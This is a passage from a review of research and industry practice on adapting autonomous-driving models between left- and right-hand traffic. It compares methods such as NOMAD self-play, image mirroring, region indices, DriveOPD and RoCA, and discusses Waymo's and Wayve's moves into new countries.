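This is weaker evidence than the mirroring test. The policy succeeded in little more than half of its drives even in Boston, so practice might have helped it almost anywhere. A similar improvement in Pittsburgh doesn't show that moving there hurt the policy as much as moving to Singapore did.

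In another of their tests, a policy that practised only in Boston did somewhat better in Singapore than one with no practice, but much worse than policies that had practised on Singapore's map. The researchers conclude that improvements from self-play are largely specific to a city. The results for TerraZero, another system trained by self-play, seem to contradict this.

### Why TerraZero drives well in Singapore

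*TerraZero*'s American-trained policy was about as realistic in Singapore as the one whose training maps included the city (0.747 against 0.748). A third policy, trained on maps from Waymo's American dataset, scored 0.753. Each figure comes from about 100 scenes, which is too few to rank the three policies reliably. But a policy that always kept right should have scored much lower.

TerraZero's safety test supports this, and it suits the question better because it checks the direction of travel. The safety score is the lowest of four scores, which measure whether the car avoids collisions, stays on the drivable area, drives in the correct direction and keeps enough time to avoid a collision. The policy controls one car while all the others follow their recorded paths, so a car on the wrong side would meet oncoming traffic. The safety score in Singapore, averaged over five policies, was 0.833,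 among the highest of the five test locations. Four of the five policies had trained only on right-hand traffic.

The most likely explanation is that TerraZero learns to follow the lanes that run in the car's direction. The policy has no explicit input for which side traffic keeps to, but its map input includes the direction of each nearby lane segment relative to the car. On a two-way street, the lanes running the car's way are on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore, so a policy that follows them will drive on the correct side in both cities without any information about national rules. In the terms of the first section, the input *x* already shows which lane is correct, so P(y | x) need not change when traffic changes sides.

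TerraZero's rewards also encourage the policy to use this information. Every tenth of a second, the policy loses points in proportion to the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the nearest lane. The size of the penalty varies from car to car during training. In ten seconds of driving straight against a lane, the policy loses about 7.9 points at the highest setting and less than 0.1 at the lowest, compared with the 1 point it earns for reaching the goal. There is a smaller penalty for straying from the middle of the lane. Cars also start in a lane facing the correct way, and their goals lie further along the permitted route.

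*TerraZero* describes its left-hand driving as emerging "without explicit supervision". This is fair in that the American-trained policy never practised on a map with left-hand traffic. But its designers had given it the direction of every nearby lane and rewarded it for following that direction, so it already had most of what it needed to drive on the left.

The policies in the NOMAD paper learned from different signals:

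| | NOMAD paper, copying humans | NOMAD paper, self-play | TerraZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input stating which side traffic keeps to | None described | None described | None |
| Direction of nearby lanes as input | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Penalty for driving against a lane | None | None | Yes |
| What training encourages | Matching the human driver's action | Reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road | Reaching the goal, obeying traffic rules and following the lane |

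The entries marked "probably" are inferences. The paper doesn't list the 13 numbers that describe each piece of road, but its mirroring procedure deals with lane orientation, so the map data evidently includes it.

Even with that information, copying people in Boston does little to teach a policy "follow the lanes that run your way" rather than "keep right", because both rules predict the same human behavior on Boston's two-way streets. The head-on crashes suggest that the copied policies at least partly learned to keep right. Self-play in Boston with NOMAD's simpler rewards does not teach a policy which rule is correct either, because those rewards penalize driving against a lane only if the car hits something or leaves the road.

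This would explain why the two systems behave so differently in Singapore, but nobody has tested it by training TerraZero without the lane penalty or without the lane directions. The paper credits the random variation of vehicle dynamics and rewards during training, but has not isolated that cause either. TerraZero also trained on far more maps. Its nuPlan data contains about 262,000 scenes from four cities, compared with 3,200 training scenes per city for NOMAD. The number of maps is probably not the main reason, though, because a TerraZero policy trained on five artificial towns averaged 0.720 for realism across the five test locations, compared with 0.731 for the best policy.

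### The missing test with cameras

Neither study tests a camera-only model on the same roads with only the driving side reversed. Both give their policies a map, which removes much of the difficulty. A camera-only model has to work out a lane's direction from what is visible, which may be impossible on the empty, unmarked roads described in the first section. The side of the road could therefore account for a larger share of its failures than the mirroring test suggests. Naeinian and colleagues measured the tenfold rise in error in a test that involved cameras, but that test changed more than the side of the road.

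The closest camera-based work is *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025), which trains steering networks on mirrored American images to prepare them for left-hand traffic. It does not measure how much of the error before adaptation comes from the side of the road.

The effect of the side of the road would be harder to isolate with images than with maps. Flipping a photograph also reverses the writing on signs and number plates, so a model might fail because the picture looks strange. Researchers could avoid this by building the same town twice in a simulator, once for each side of the road, with readable signs and the correct markings and traffic. They could then train a camera-only model in one version and test it in the other. Because everything else would stay the same, any loss in performance would come from the side of the road and the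 changes to signs and markings that go with it.

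## How can one model learn to drive on both sides?

Researchers have tried five main ways of preparing a driving model for the other side of the road: mirroring its training images, telling it where it is, giving it the local rules in words, letting it practise on a map of the new city, and training it further on selected local recordings. All five have improved results in tests, but researchers who used mirroring, map practice or further training only converted a model from one side to the other, and they tested the converted model only in the new place. A manufacturer that wants a single model for France and Britain would also need to know that it still keeps right in France after learning to keep left in Britain.

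### Mirroring the recordings

A company with many recordings from right-hand traffic and few from left-hand traffic can flip its images left to right. It then has to reverse the steering as well. If *I* is the image and *θ* is the steering angle, positive to the right, each training example changes as follows:

(*I*, *θ*) → (flipped *I*, −*θ*)

Flipping camera images from right-hand traffic horizontally puts the car, the oncoming traffic and the bends where they would be in left-hand traffic. A right-hand bend becomes a left-hand bend, so the driver's turn to the right has to become a turn to the left. But the flip also reverses writing, and it can't convert national sign designs or local rules such as those on turning at a red light.

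*Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* tests mirroring on PilotNet, a small network that turns a front camera image directly into a steering angle. The researchers trained one version on American recordings and another on the same recordings flipped left to right. They then fine-tuned both versions by training them further on a smaller set of 30,000 images from about five hours of highway driving in Queensland, Australia. Because highways are mostly straight, they chose images with varied steering. They repeated the experiment with ResNet, a deeper network.

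The table gives the mean squared steering error on Australian highways and the share of the network's attention that fell to the left of the car's lane:

| Training data | PilotNet, error | PilotNet, attention to the left | ResNet, error | ResNet, attention to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 343.59 | 25.3% | 359.57 | 16.14% |
| Flipped American | 930.03 | 74.97% | 824.27 | 64.92% |
| American, then Australian | 4.17 | 41.16% | 4.18 | 43.95% |
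| Flipped American, then Australian | 3.51 | 53.35% | 3.88 | 52.19% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the Australian recordings. Flipping the American images beforehand reduced the remaining error by another 16% in PilotNet and 7% in ResNet. If the angles are in degrees, PilotNet's typical error fell only slightly, from about 2.0 to 1.9 degrees.

Flipped images alone made the steering much worse than ordinary American images did. The researchers blame reversed signs, text and other features that a flip gets wrong, and describe the predictions as random. Reversed text probably can't explain so large an error, because they shrank the images to 200 by 66 pixels, which would reduce most signs to a small blur. The predictions also had a negative correlation with the correct angles, −0.47 for PilotNet and −0.55 for ResNet, so the networks tended to steer the wrong way rather than randomly.

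A simpler explanation is that the steering angles had the wrong sign. The paper describes flipping the images but doesn't mention reversing the angles. A network trained on flipped images with the original angles would learn to steer left on right-hand bends. A different sign convention in the Australian data could have the same effect. Neither would explain everything, since PilotNet also had a slightly negative correlation (−0.18) after training on ordinary American images. But until someone checks the signs, we can't tell from this experiment how well correctly mirrored data works without local recordings.

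The attention figures come from Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the network's output. Flipping before fine-tuning raised PilotNet's attention to the left from 41.16% to 53.35%, which the researchers present as a sign that it had adapted to left-hand traffic. But the networks trained only on flipped images had the highest attention to the left and steered worst, so a higher percentage doesn't by itself mean better driving.

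Low errors are also easy to get on a highway. The best PilotNet had an error of 3.51 and a correlation of 0.44. These figures imply that a model that always predicted the average steering angle would have had an error of at most about 4.4. The PilotNet fine-tuned without flipping, at 4.17, was hardly better than that. The paper also calls its correlations slopes, and if they are slopes, the limit would be higher. The test was open-loop and left out city streets, so it did not measure performance at junctions, where the change of side matters more than on a highway with separate carriageways.

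### Telling the model where it is

The first section introduced a model that receives a region index, so that examples from the two sides of the road need not contradict each other. Zhu and colleagues built it in 2023 and called it AnyD. It turns an image into a path in five steps:

1. An image network produces 512 feature channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern.
2. The region index selects a list of 512 numbers that the model has learned for that region.
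3. An attention module combines this list with the image features and calculates a weight for every channel. It does this three times in parallel, in units called heads, and also calculates how much each head should count.
4. The model multiplies each channel by its combined weight, which strengthens some visual features and weakens others.
5. A separate branch for each navigation command, such as "left" or "forward", turns the adjusted features and the car's speed into a path.

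A location module lets the planner choose different paths from the same image in Boston and Singapore, while the two cities share almost all of the network. The module adds only about 0.1 million parameters to a planner with 24.1 million.

Training minimises a sum of three losses:

L = L(copying) + 0.001 · L(command) + 0.0001 · L(region)

The first loss is the usual behaviour cloning loss. The second addresses the shortage of turns in ordinary driving, where "forward" commands outnumber "left" commands ten to one. It compares the paths the model plans for every command in the same scene, and rewards the model when the path for the actual command is closer to the human's path than the others. The third loss pushes the model to use its heads in similar proportions within a city and in different proportions between cities.

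Zhu and colleagues trained AnyD on about 245,000 samples from 11 cities, of which only Singapore has left-hand traffic. They tried central training and two kinds of federated learning, with each city as one participant. FedAvg simply averages the participants' updates, while FedDyn also adjusts the local training to stop the participants' models from drifting apart. The average path errors, in metres, were:

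| Training | Model | All 11 cities | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Same planner without location | 1.16 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| Central | AnyD | 1.05 | 0.82 | 1.03 |
| FedAvg | Without AnyD | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.21 |
| FedAvg | AnyD | 1.20 | 0.81 | 1.07 |
| FedDyn | Without AnyD | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| FedDyn | AnyD | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

AnyD helped in every setting, but its gain in Singapore was always smaller than its average gain. Under central training, two older planners that received no location did slightly better in Singapore, with errors of 1.01 and 1.02 metres. If knowing the location mattered mainly because of the side of the road, the gain should have been largest in Singapore. Perhaps a model trained on both sides can usually tell which side to use from clues in the images there, such as oncoming cars. The test is also only open-loop.

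How the model receives its location also matters. Simply attaching the region's numbers to the image features reduced the average error from 1.16 to 1.14 metres. The attention module reduced it to 1.09, and the two extra losses to 1.05.

The federated version with FedDyn had a lower average error than central training, although no city shared its recordings. The region's learned numbers also stayed in the city, so the server didn't receive them. The advantage was uneven, however. The error in Austin rose from 1.16 to 1.50 metres, and at the last of the five predicted points the two versions were practically equal on average (1.92 and 1.93 metres). The experiment also gave each city its own participant, which is tidier than a real fleet, where a French car may send an update after a week in Kent. (An operator could also train separate federated models for groups of similar vehicles.)

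Zhu and colleagues then tested AnyD in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. They changed one of three towns to left-hand traffic and made drivers and pedestrians more aggressive in another. AnyD achieved a driving score of 0.50, compared with 0.36 for an older planner. The score combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions. This is the most relevant test of the question because one model had to drive on both sides, and its actions affected the situations it faced next. However, the paper gives only a combined score for the three towns, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the left-hand one.

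There is some evidence of what the model learned about Singapore. When the researchers gave it the same image with two different region indices, it focused on the middle and right of the image with the Boston index and on the left with the Singapore index. The model also used its heads differently in Singapore from most other cities. But Miami, where traffic keeps right, stood out in the same way, so part of the difference probably comes from tropical scenery.

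Adding another city also raised the error of an older planner without location input, but not AnyD's. After further training on data that included recordings from Guangzhou, China, the older planner's error in the first 11 cities rose from 1.24 to 1.33 metres, while AnyD's went from 1.05 to 1.04. AnyD's error in Guangzhou was also slightly lower (0.84 metres against 0.87). The two planners differ in other ways too, so these differences may not be due to location alone. Guangzhou drives on the right, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of adding a country with the opposite rule.

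AnyD can't take a location as input if that location was absent from its training data. An index for Britain would select a list of numbers that the model had never learned, so the manufacturer would first need British recordings to train it on. Zhu and colleagues also warn that training a single model may be difficult when locations differ drastically.

### Giving the model the rules in words

LLaDA, a system from 2024, used a large language model to interpret the published local traffic code and correct driving plans that broke it. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, this works for explicit rules but struggles with behavior that depends on the shape of the road. A traffic code can require drivers to keep left, for example, but it doesn't specify the right speed and line through a narrow bend.

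LLaDA's own evaluation was a small open-loop test in which the system received the name of the region. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) sets models the harder task of working out from an image which country's rules apply. It has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about driving scenes from six countries: Japan, Singapore, Britain and India, where traffic keeps left, and China and the United States, where it keeps right. The questions never name the country, and the wrong options include actions that would be correct elsewhere.

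To make the questions, the researchers compiled a handbook of local rules for 13 kinds of situation, such as turning on red or overtaking. They searched six driving datasets for matching scenes and used a large vision-language model to write questions about them. They then substituted other countries' rules and dropped the questions whose answers didn't depend on the country. An automated check, which agreed with human experts 91% of the time, removed further errors.

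The models they tested did much worse in some countries than in others, but the division was not between left and right. InternVL3-8B, for example, answered questions about what was in the scene with these accuracies:

| United States | India | Britain | Singapore | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93.4% | 87.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% | 75.3% | 17.6% |

Only Japan stands out. China, where traffic keeps right, ranks below three of the four countries that keep left. Ma and colleagues say that in Japan, models often detect the relevant cue, such as the inverted-triangle stop sign, but don't connect it with the correct rule.

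Giving InternVL3-8B the relevant rule raised its accuracy from 61.0% to 77.2% on all questions, and to 95.8% on the Japanese questions. Asking it to reason step by step without the rule lowered its overall accuracy to 57.4%. Models also tended to follow whatever rule they received, and did worse when it didn't apply to the scene.

Some of the gain comes from the rule revealing the answer. InternVL3-8B scored 65.5% with the rule but no image, higher than it scored with the image but no rule. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%. A high score with the rule therefore doesn't mean the model connected the rule with what was on the road.

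Ma and colleagues also developed DriveOPD, a training method that puts the rules into the model's parameters so that the car doesn't have to look them up. It uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student:

1. The student receives an image and a question, and writes an answer.
2. The teacher receives the same image and question together with the country's handbook, in which "this country" replaces the country's name.
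3. For each word of the student's answer, the method compares the probabilities that the two copies give to the possible next words.
4. Training changes the student so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's. The teacher stays fixed.

The quantity to minimise is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL( P(answer | image, question, rules) ‖ P(answer | image, question) )

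If training succeeds, the student model answers as if it had been given the handbook. When the questions included no rules, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 77.3% for InternVL3-8B and from 57.9% to 75.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another vision-language model. Differences between countries also shrank by more than half.

However, Ma and colleagues trained and tested DriveOPD on the same 5,053 questions. They argue that this isn't leakage in the usual sense, because the student never received the correct answers. But the original models answer 70% to 77% of the questions correctly when given the relevant rule, so a student that copies such a teacher could memorise mostly correct answers to these questions. A fair test would use new questions, and preferably new scenes. The benchmark also involves no driving, and choosing "keep left" from four options is much easier than staying on the left through a busy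 junction.

### Practising on the new city's map

The mirroring test in the last section used NOMAD's starting policies, before any practice in the new city. NOMAD itself improves those policies through self-play on the new city's map, without recordings of how people drive there. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* describes the following steps for a policy trained in Boston and moved to Singapore:

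1. The researchers take 3,200 pieces of Singapore's lane map and create eight traffic scenes on each, 25,600 in all.
2. For each scene, a simple program places cars in lanes, facing the permitted way, and gives them speeds based on the local limit.
3. It sets each moving car's goal by following the connected lanes ahead for 5 to 200 metres.
4. Copies of the Boston policy control all the moving cars and try to reach their goals.
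5. Training strengthens the actions that led to higher rewards, and the process repeats for a billion steps.

The policy learns to drive on the left from the map, without any explicit rule. Singapore's lanes run on the left, so the cars' starting points and goals are both on the left. A policy that drifts to the right risks a head-on collision.

A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. These rewards alone would allow a policy to drive in ways that no human would, for example with violent steering. NOMAD therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from the Boston policy, again measured by KL divergence. In simplified form, training maximises:

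reward − 0.08 × KL( Boston policy ‖ new policy )

This penalty is high when the new policy rarely takes an action that the Boston policy would probably have taken in the same situation. It preserves ordinary skills such as smooth braking and, in principle, the habit of keeping right. The weight of 0.08 is evidently low enough for the rewards to overcome that habit where it causes crashes.

The results in Singapore were:

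| Policy | Drives that reached the goal | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Boston policy without practice | 42.25% | 0.680 |
| Policy that copied drivers in Singapore | 55.49% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87.28% to 94.27% | 0.757 to 0.770 |
| Human driving, converted to the policy's movements | 88.26% | 0.806 |

NOMAD's results are ranges because the researchers saved many versions of the model during training, and the versions that succeeded most often were slightly less realistic. Converting the human driving rounds off the drivers' movements, which makes some cars miss their goals. So although some versions succeeded more often than the converted human driving, they aren't necessarily better than human drivers.

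Most of the improvement came from cars staying on the road. The share of drives that left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, and the share with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. In the other direction, from Singapore to Boston, failures of all kinds fell from 63.3% to 13.6%. In the Boston scene where the Singapore policy had kept left and collided head-on, all four cars now kept right and reached their goals.

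Both the starting policy and the local map contributed. A policy trained by self-play in Singapore without starting from the Boston policy reached nearly every goal but drove much less realistically. Practice in Boston alone improved driving in Singapore much less. Adding recordings of human driving in Singapore to the training improved only modestly on NOMAD, so the map supplied most of what the policy needed.

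NOMAD did use some information from recordings of Singapore's traffic. The researchers estimated the traffic density from them and, because the map had no speed limits, substituted the highest starting speed recorded on each piece of map. A manufacturer could probably get the density and speed limits from public sources, and the researchers found that a moderately wrong density made little difference.

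The limits of the mirroring test, such as the lack of camera images, also apply here. The training and test scenes also came from the same small district. The researchers acknowledge that a map can't capture local customs and may leave out details such as kerbside parking.

### Choosing which local recordings to use

The most obvious method is to train the model further on local recordings, though collecting and processing them takes most of the effort. Yasarla and colleagues designed RoCA to help a model learn more from each recording, and to work even when the recording lacks the human driver's path.

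RoCA adds a kind of reference collection to an existing planner. The researchers sort 7,168 paths from human driving into 112 groups, such as different kinds of left turn. For each path, the system learns a description of the situations in which it is suitable. When the car meets a new scene, RoCA compares the planner's description of it with those in the collection and combines the paths that belong to the most similar ones. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty:

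uncertainty = k(e, e) − k(e, B) k(B, B)⁻¹ k(B, e) + noise

Here *e* is the new scene's description, *B* is the set of stored descriptions in the chosen group, and *k* measures how similar two descriptions are. The second term is larger when the new scene closely resembles the stored ones, and subtracting it lowers the uncertainty, which stays high if the scene resembles none of them.

RoCA can improve a planner before the move by training it to agree with these predictions as well as with the human drivers. After the move, it can use its own predictions as substitute answers for local images that come without a human path. Yasarla and colleagues tested both uses between Boston and Singapore. The path errors for their stronger planner, SparseDrive-S, were, in metres:

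| Training | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|
| First city only | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| First city only, with RoCA | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| RoCA, with local images but no human paths | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on local images and human paths | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| RoCA, with local images and human paths | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Yasarla and colleagues write that RoCA without human paths beats ordinary fine-tuning with them in most cases. This is true of their weaker planner, VAD-T, but SparseDrive-S had a lower path error with ordinary fine-tuning on human paths in both directions of transfer. Local driving seems to contain information that RoCA can't reconstruct from images. This would make sense for the side of the road, because RoCA derives its substitutes for local paths from those that people drove in the first city. Paths from Boston include tight right turns and wide left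 turns, and Singapore needs the opposite.

Yasarla and colleagues also trained single planners on recordings from both cities. Across both cities combined, training with RoCA lowered the path error from 0.91 to 0.76 metres for VAD-T and from 0.65 to 0.63 metres for SparseDrive-S. They don't report separate results for each city in this test, so it's unclear whether driving improved on both sides of the road.

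RoCA's uncertainty estimates can also be used to choose which local recordings to train on. The researchers fine-tuned SparseDrive-S on 15% of the Singapore data, chosen either at random or by highest uncertainty. Choosing by uncertainty reduced the error from 0.82 to 0.79 metres with ordinary fine-tuning and from 0.63 to 0.56 metres with RoCA's training, so the training method helped more than the selection did. The 0.56 metres is almost as good as the result of ordinary fine-tuning on all the data (0.54).

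Selecting data with RoCA reduces the work of processing recordings and training on them, but not the amount of driving, because the cars must record everything before RoCA can select from it. All of these tests were open-loop, and none shows how much of the improvement had to do with the side of the road.

### What each method needs from the new country

The methods differ most in what a manufacturer must obtain before the first car can drive in the new country:

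| Method | Needed from the new country for training | Needed in the car | Tested on both sides with one model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring and fine-tuning | Recordings with steering angles | Camera | No |
| AnyD | Recordings with human paths | Camera, speed, route command and region | Yes |
| DriveOPD | Rule book, local images and questions | Camera | Yes, but only with written questions |
| NOMAD | Lane map, speed limits and rough traffic density | Map and positions of other vehicles | No |
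| RoCA | Recordings, preferably with human paths (none for a smaller gain) | Cameras | Yes, but only in open loop |

LLaDA needs only the traffic code and the car's location, but it corrects an existing planner's plans without training the planner to drive in the new country.

The methods can't be ranked by their results because each used a different task and measure. For a manufacturer with a good lane map and a planner that can read it, NOMAD has the strongest evidence of a large gain without local recordings. Planners that rely on cameras alone gained the most from local recordings, although RoCA reduced the path error somewhat without them. A region index is by far the easiest addition, since any car with satellite navigation can supply one, but it only helps once the model has been trained on examples from that region.

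Mirroring and a region index could also work together, though none of these papers tests this. A French manufacturer could flip its French recordings, reverse the steering and label the copies with the British index. The model would then have many examples of keeping left before any of the manufacturer's cars drove in Britain, and the index would let it distinguish the copies from the French originals. The manufacturer would still need recordings from Britain to teach the model the signs, markings and rules that mirroring gets wrong.

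## What do companies do when they take a system to the other side of the road?

Companies that take a self-driving system to the other side of the road usually begin with human drivers, who record the local streets. The system trains on local data and then drives itself with a person ready to take over. Several companies have got this far, but none appears to have published a measurement of how much the change of side affected its system. The main moves so far are:

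| Company | Trained mainly in | Taken to | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | United States (right) | London (left) | Supervised tests, public service expected in 2027 |
| Waymo | United States (right) | Tokyo (left) | Tests, launch planned for 2027 |
| Wayve | Britain (left) | United States and Germany (right) | Tests since 2024 and 2025 |
| Baidu | Mainland China (right) | Hong Kong (left) | Tests since 2024 |
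| Baidu and Pony.ai | Mainland China (right) | London (left) | Announced with Uber, and in Baidu's case also with Lyft |
| Tesla | United States (right) | Australia and New Zealand (left) | Supervised driver assistance since 2025 |

### Waymo's route to London

Waymo runs driverless taxis in more than 15 American cities. It began testing in Tokyo in April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2025, Waymo (2025) announced plans to offer driverless rides in London in 2026.

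Waymo began manual driving in London in December, according to Leggett's *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London* (2026). The following month, Eastern Eye's *Waymo fleet trains on London's unique streets ahead of driverless taxi rollout* described a fleet of 24 cars that people had driven around the city for two months. Ben Loewenstein, Waymo's head of policy for Britain and Europe, picked out zebra crossings as something the cars had to learn. A mirrored American street would not contain these crossings, which usually have flashing yellow beacons instead of traffic lights, and where drivers and pedestrians often rely on eye contact to decide who goes first.

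In April 2026 Waymo's cars began to drive themselves in London, with trained specialists at the wheel. Waymo said that its local drivers had by then covered tens of thousands of miles on London roads, and that it had used this mileage to train the system in a simulated London. It had also tested the cars on a closed course. Waymo thus combined local recordings with practice in a virtual copy of the new city, two of the approaches from the previous section.

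Waymo also maps the streets before it offers a service. If its maps record the direction of each lane, the system can find the correct side much as TerraZero's policy did in Singapore. That might explain why Waymo's announcements cover crossings and street layout more than keeping left, but this is a guess.

The London cars are Jaguars built for Waymo's American operations, so the steering wheel is on the left. Waymo says that its software does not need a human at the controls and that its specialists are trained to drive such cars on British roads. Using the same cars keeps the sensors in the same places. The human drivers, however, sit next to the kerb, further from oncoming traffic than they would in a British car.

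Little of this preparation is specific to left-hand traffic. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes the same first steps, mapping and tests with specialist drivers. CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year* reports that the company also planned to start there with specialists driving. Germany and Spain both drive on the right. Waymo may collect more data or test for longer when it moves to a country that drives on the other side, but the outline of the process does not show this.

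Herger (2026) notes in *Waymo Aims to Launch in Tokyo in 2027* that Tokyo combines left-hand traffic with streets much narrower than American ones. Waymo works there with the taxi app GO and the taxi company Nihon Kotsu. Waymo started testing in Tokyo eight months before it started manual driving in London, so it already had some experience of left-hand traffic. London is therefore not a clean test of a system that has only driven on the right.

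### Is the system "generalizing very well"?

When the autonomous tests in London began, a Waymo co-founder said the company's core driving AI was "generalizing very well", as Semafor reported. In its own announcement, Waymo made the stronger claim that its method "ensures" that the system generalises safely to new places.

The announcement supports this with crash figures from the United States. Waymo calculated that, over 170 million driverless miles, its cars had 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo publishes data behind these comparisons, so they are better supported than the claim about generalising, but they cover driving on the right in cities where Waymo already operates.

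London's mileage is far too small for this kind of comparison. Waymo estimated that it prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days while driving over 4 million miles a week. Together with the 92% reduction, this implies that human drivers would have roughly one such crash every 4 million miles, so almost any driver, good or bad, would probably cover tens of thousands of miles without one.

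Waymo's April announcement doesn't give the number of specialist takeovers per thousand miles. We would learn more about London from that figure, especially if it came with the reason for each takeover. If Waymo also separated out the times when a car headed for the wrong side of the road, the figure would help to answer the question that the Boston and Singapore tests left open.

The transport committee of the London Assembly, an elected body that scrutinises the city's mayor, was also not convinced that safety findings from American cities would hold on London's more complex roads. The Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) notes that operators base their safety claims on those findings. The committee also heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there and who questioned the claims themselves.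 The committee's concerns included hesitant cars and unexpected manoeuvres. These doubts are reasonable, but they aren't measurements of how the cars drive in London either.

### Why London still has no driverless taxis

Waymo originally promised that its London service would start in 2026. In January, The Independent's *Waymo announces ambitious timeline for London launch of its driverless taxis* gave a target of the fourth quarter, while other reports from the spring mentioned September. In mid-September, Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*, found that Waymo still had no permit. CNA reported on 20 October that the company was still aiming to launch that year, but in November Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* reported that nobody expected a launch before 2027.

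To carry passengers without a driver in London, a company needs a permit from the national government and consent from Transport for London (TfL). In November Waymo lacked the permit, and TfL had not published its guidelines. *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) attributes the delays to infighting at TfL, the limits of the technology and a political struggle at City Hall. None of these accounts lists left-hand traffic as a cause, so the missed dates are poor evidence about how hard it is to switch sides of the road.

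In September 2026, Uber began offering supervised self-driving rides in London in Ford Mustang Mach-E cars that use software from Wayve, a British company. Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) calls it London's first self-driving taxi service, but every car has a driver ready to intervene. Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) explains that the cars have ordinary private-hire licences, which legally require a human driver. The London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026) gives a limit of 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, and Kersley counted 12 at the launch.

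Wayve developed its system in Britain, so it did not have to switch sides of the road for the London service. Its cars still make mistakes there. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London* relays a case from the magazine Autocar in which a car in Whitehall stopped behind a vehicle parked in the middle of the road, apparently mistaking it for the end of a queue. The safety driver had to steer around it. If an American system had made the same mistake, people might easily have blamed its unfamiliarity with British roads.

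### The collision on the Old Kent Road

Late on 27 June 2026, a Waymo car on the Old Kent Road in south London left a queue of traffic to turn right into a side street and hit an oncoming motorcycle. In left-hand traffic a right turn crosses the oncoming lane, so this looks like a mistake that a system trained in America might make. Many people who saw a photograph of the scene online took it as proof that self-driving cars are dangerous.

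In a statement to O'Malley (2026) in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style car-centric*, however, Waymo said that a specialist was driving the car manually. The company also said that the collision happened at low speed, and that the motorcyclist could stand and walk afterwards and declined an ambulance. O'Malley adds, without naming a source, that the car had been driving itself along the road, and that the specialist switched the software off while the car stood in the queue and then pulled out.

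Waymo said it was cooperating with a review by local authorities, but no findings are known. Without the car's logs or an official report, the only evidence that a human was driving is the company's statement. If a human was driving, the collision is not evidence of how the software handles right turns in Britain. The driver's seat was on the left, which can make it harder to see past a queue when turning right, but there is no evidence that this contributed to the crash.

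Two other incidents also need care:

- In April a Waymo car drove through police tape at a crime scene in Harlesden, in north-west London. Elliott, in *'Driverless’ taxi crashes into London crime scene as detectives probe double stabbing*, first describes the car as fully autonomous, then reports Waymo's statement that a person was driving and that the driver had been suspended. Waymo also claimed that the software would have recognised the danger and stopped. That is hard to accept without a test, since the same article mentions a driverless Waymo that ended up at a crime scene in Atlanta.
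- In May, Waymo cars turned into the same dead-end street three times in a week, according to residents quoted in LBC's *Waymo self-driving car wakes London street at 4am*. It isn't clear whether the software or a person was driving. A fault in the map or the route seems a more likely explanation than the side of the road.

Manual driving is supposed to give the system good examples, so mistakes like the one in Harlesden also matter for training. A company that trains its system to imitate its test drivers would want to remove recordings of such mistakes first.

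### Wayve's move in the other direction

Wayve had trained its system mainly in Britain, so it moved from left-hand to right-hand traffic when it began testing in San Francisco in late 2024. In 2025 it said that 500 hours of additional American driving data, collected over eight weeks, had brought the system's performance in the United States up to its British level.

Wayve's 500 hours is the clearest figure from any company on how much local data a change of side takes. That is a lot by the standards of academic research, about four times the 128 hours of nuPlan that come with camera and lidar recordings. But Wayve measured the performance itself, and the model had to learn American signs, junctions and driving habits from those 500 hours, as well as keeping right. The figure also doesn't show whether the American recordings made the model drive better or worse in Britain.

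Wayve then tested the model in Germany, where traffic also keeps right, before training it on German data. It said the model drove three times as well there as it had on its first American drives, before it had any American data. One explanation is that the model had learned to keep right in America and could use this in Germany. But Wayve had also improved the model in the meantime, and German roads may resemble British ones more than San Francisco's do. To separate these explanations, the company could have tested its older model, trained only on British data, in Germany.

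Wayve's next country was Japan, where traffic keeps left as in Britain. The company says its cars drove in more than 500 cities across Europe, North America and Japan in 2025, and presents this as evidence that its system can drive in places that are new to it. The number of cities doesn't show how often the system failed, because the cars could have needed many interventions or few. The model had also trained on both sides of the road by then, so a new city rarely meant driving on an unfamiliar side.

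Wayve's approach makes its results more relevant than Waymo's to camera-based models. According to UA.News, Wayve's system uses sensors and ordinary satellite-navigation maps, without the high-precision local maps that many robotaxis depend on. It therefore has to get more of its lane information from its sensors.

### Baidu, Pony.ai and Tesla

Baidu, a Chinese technology company that runs robotaxis in mainland China, first tested its cars in left-hand traffic in Hong Kong. The city gave it a pilot licence in November 2024 for ten cars on North Lantau, near the airport. Hong Kong is a convenient first step because it is close to Baidu's existing operations and uses Chinese writing, though many of its road rules and signs follow British practice.

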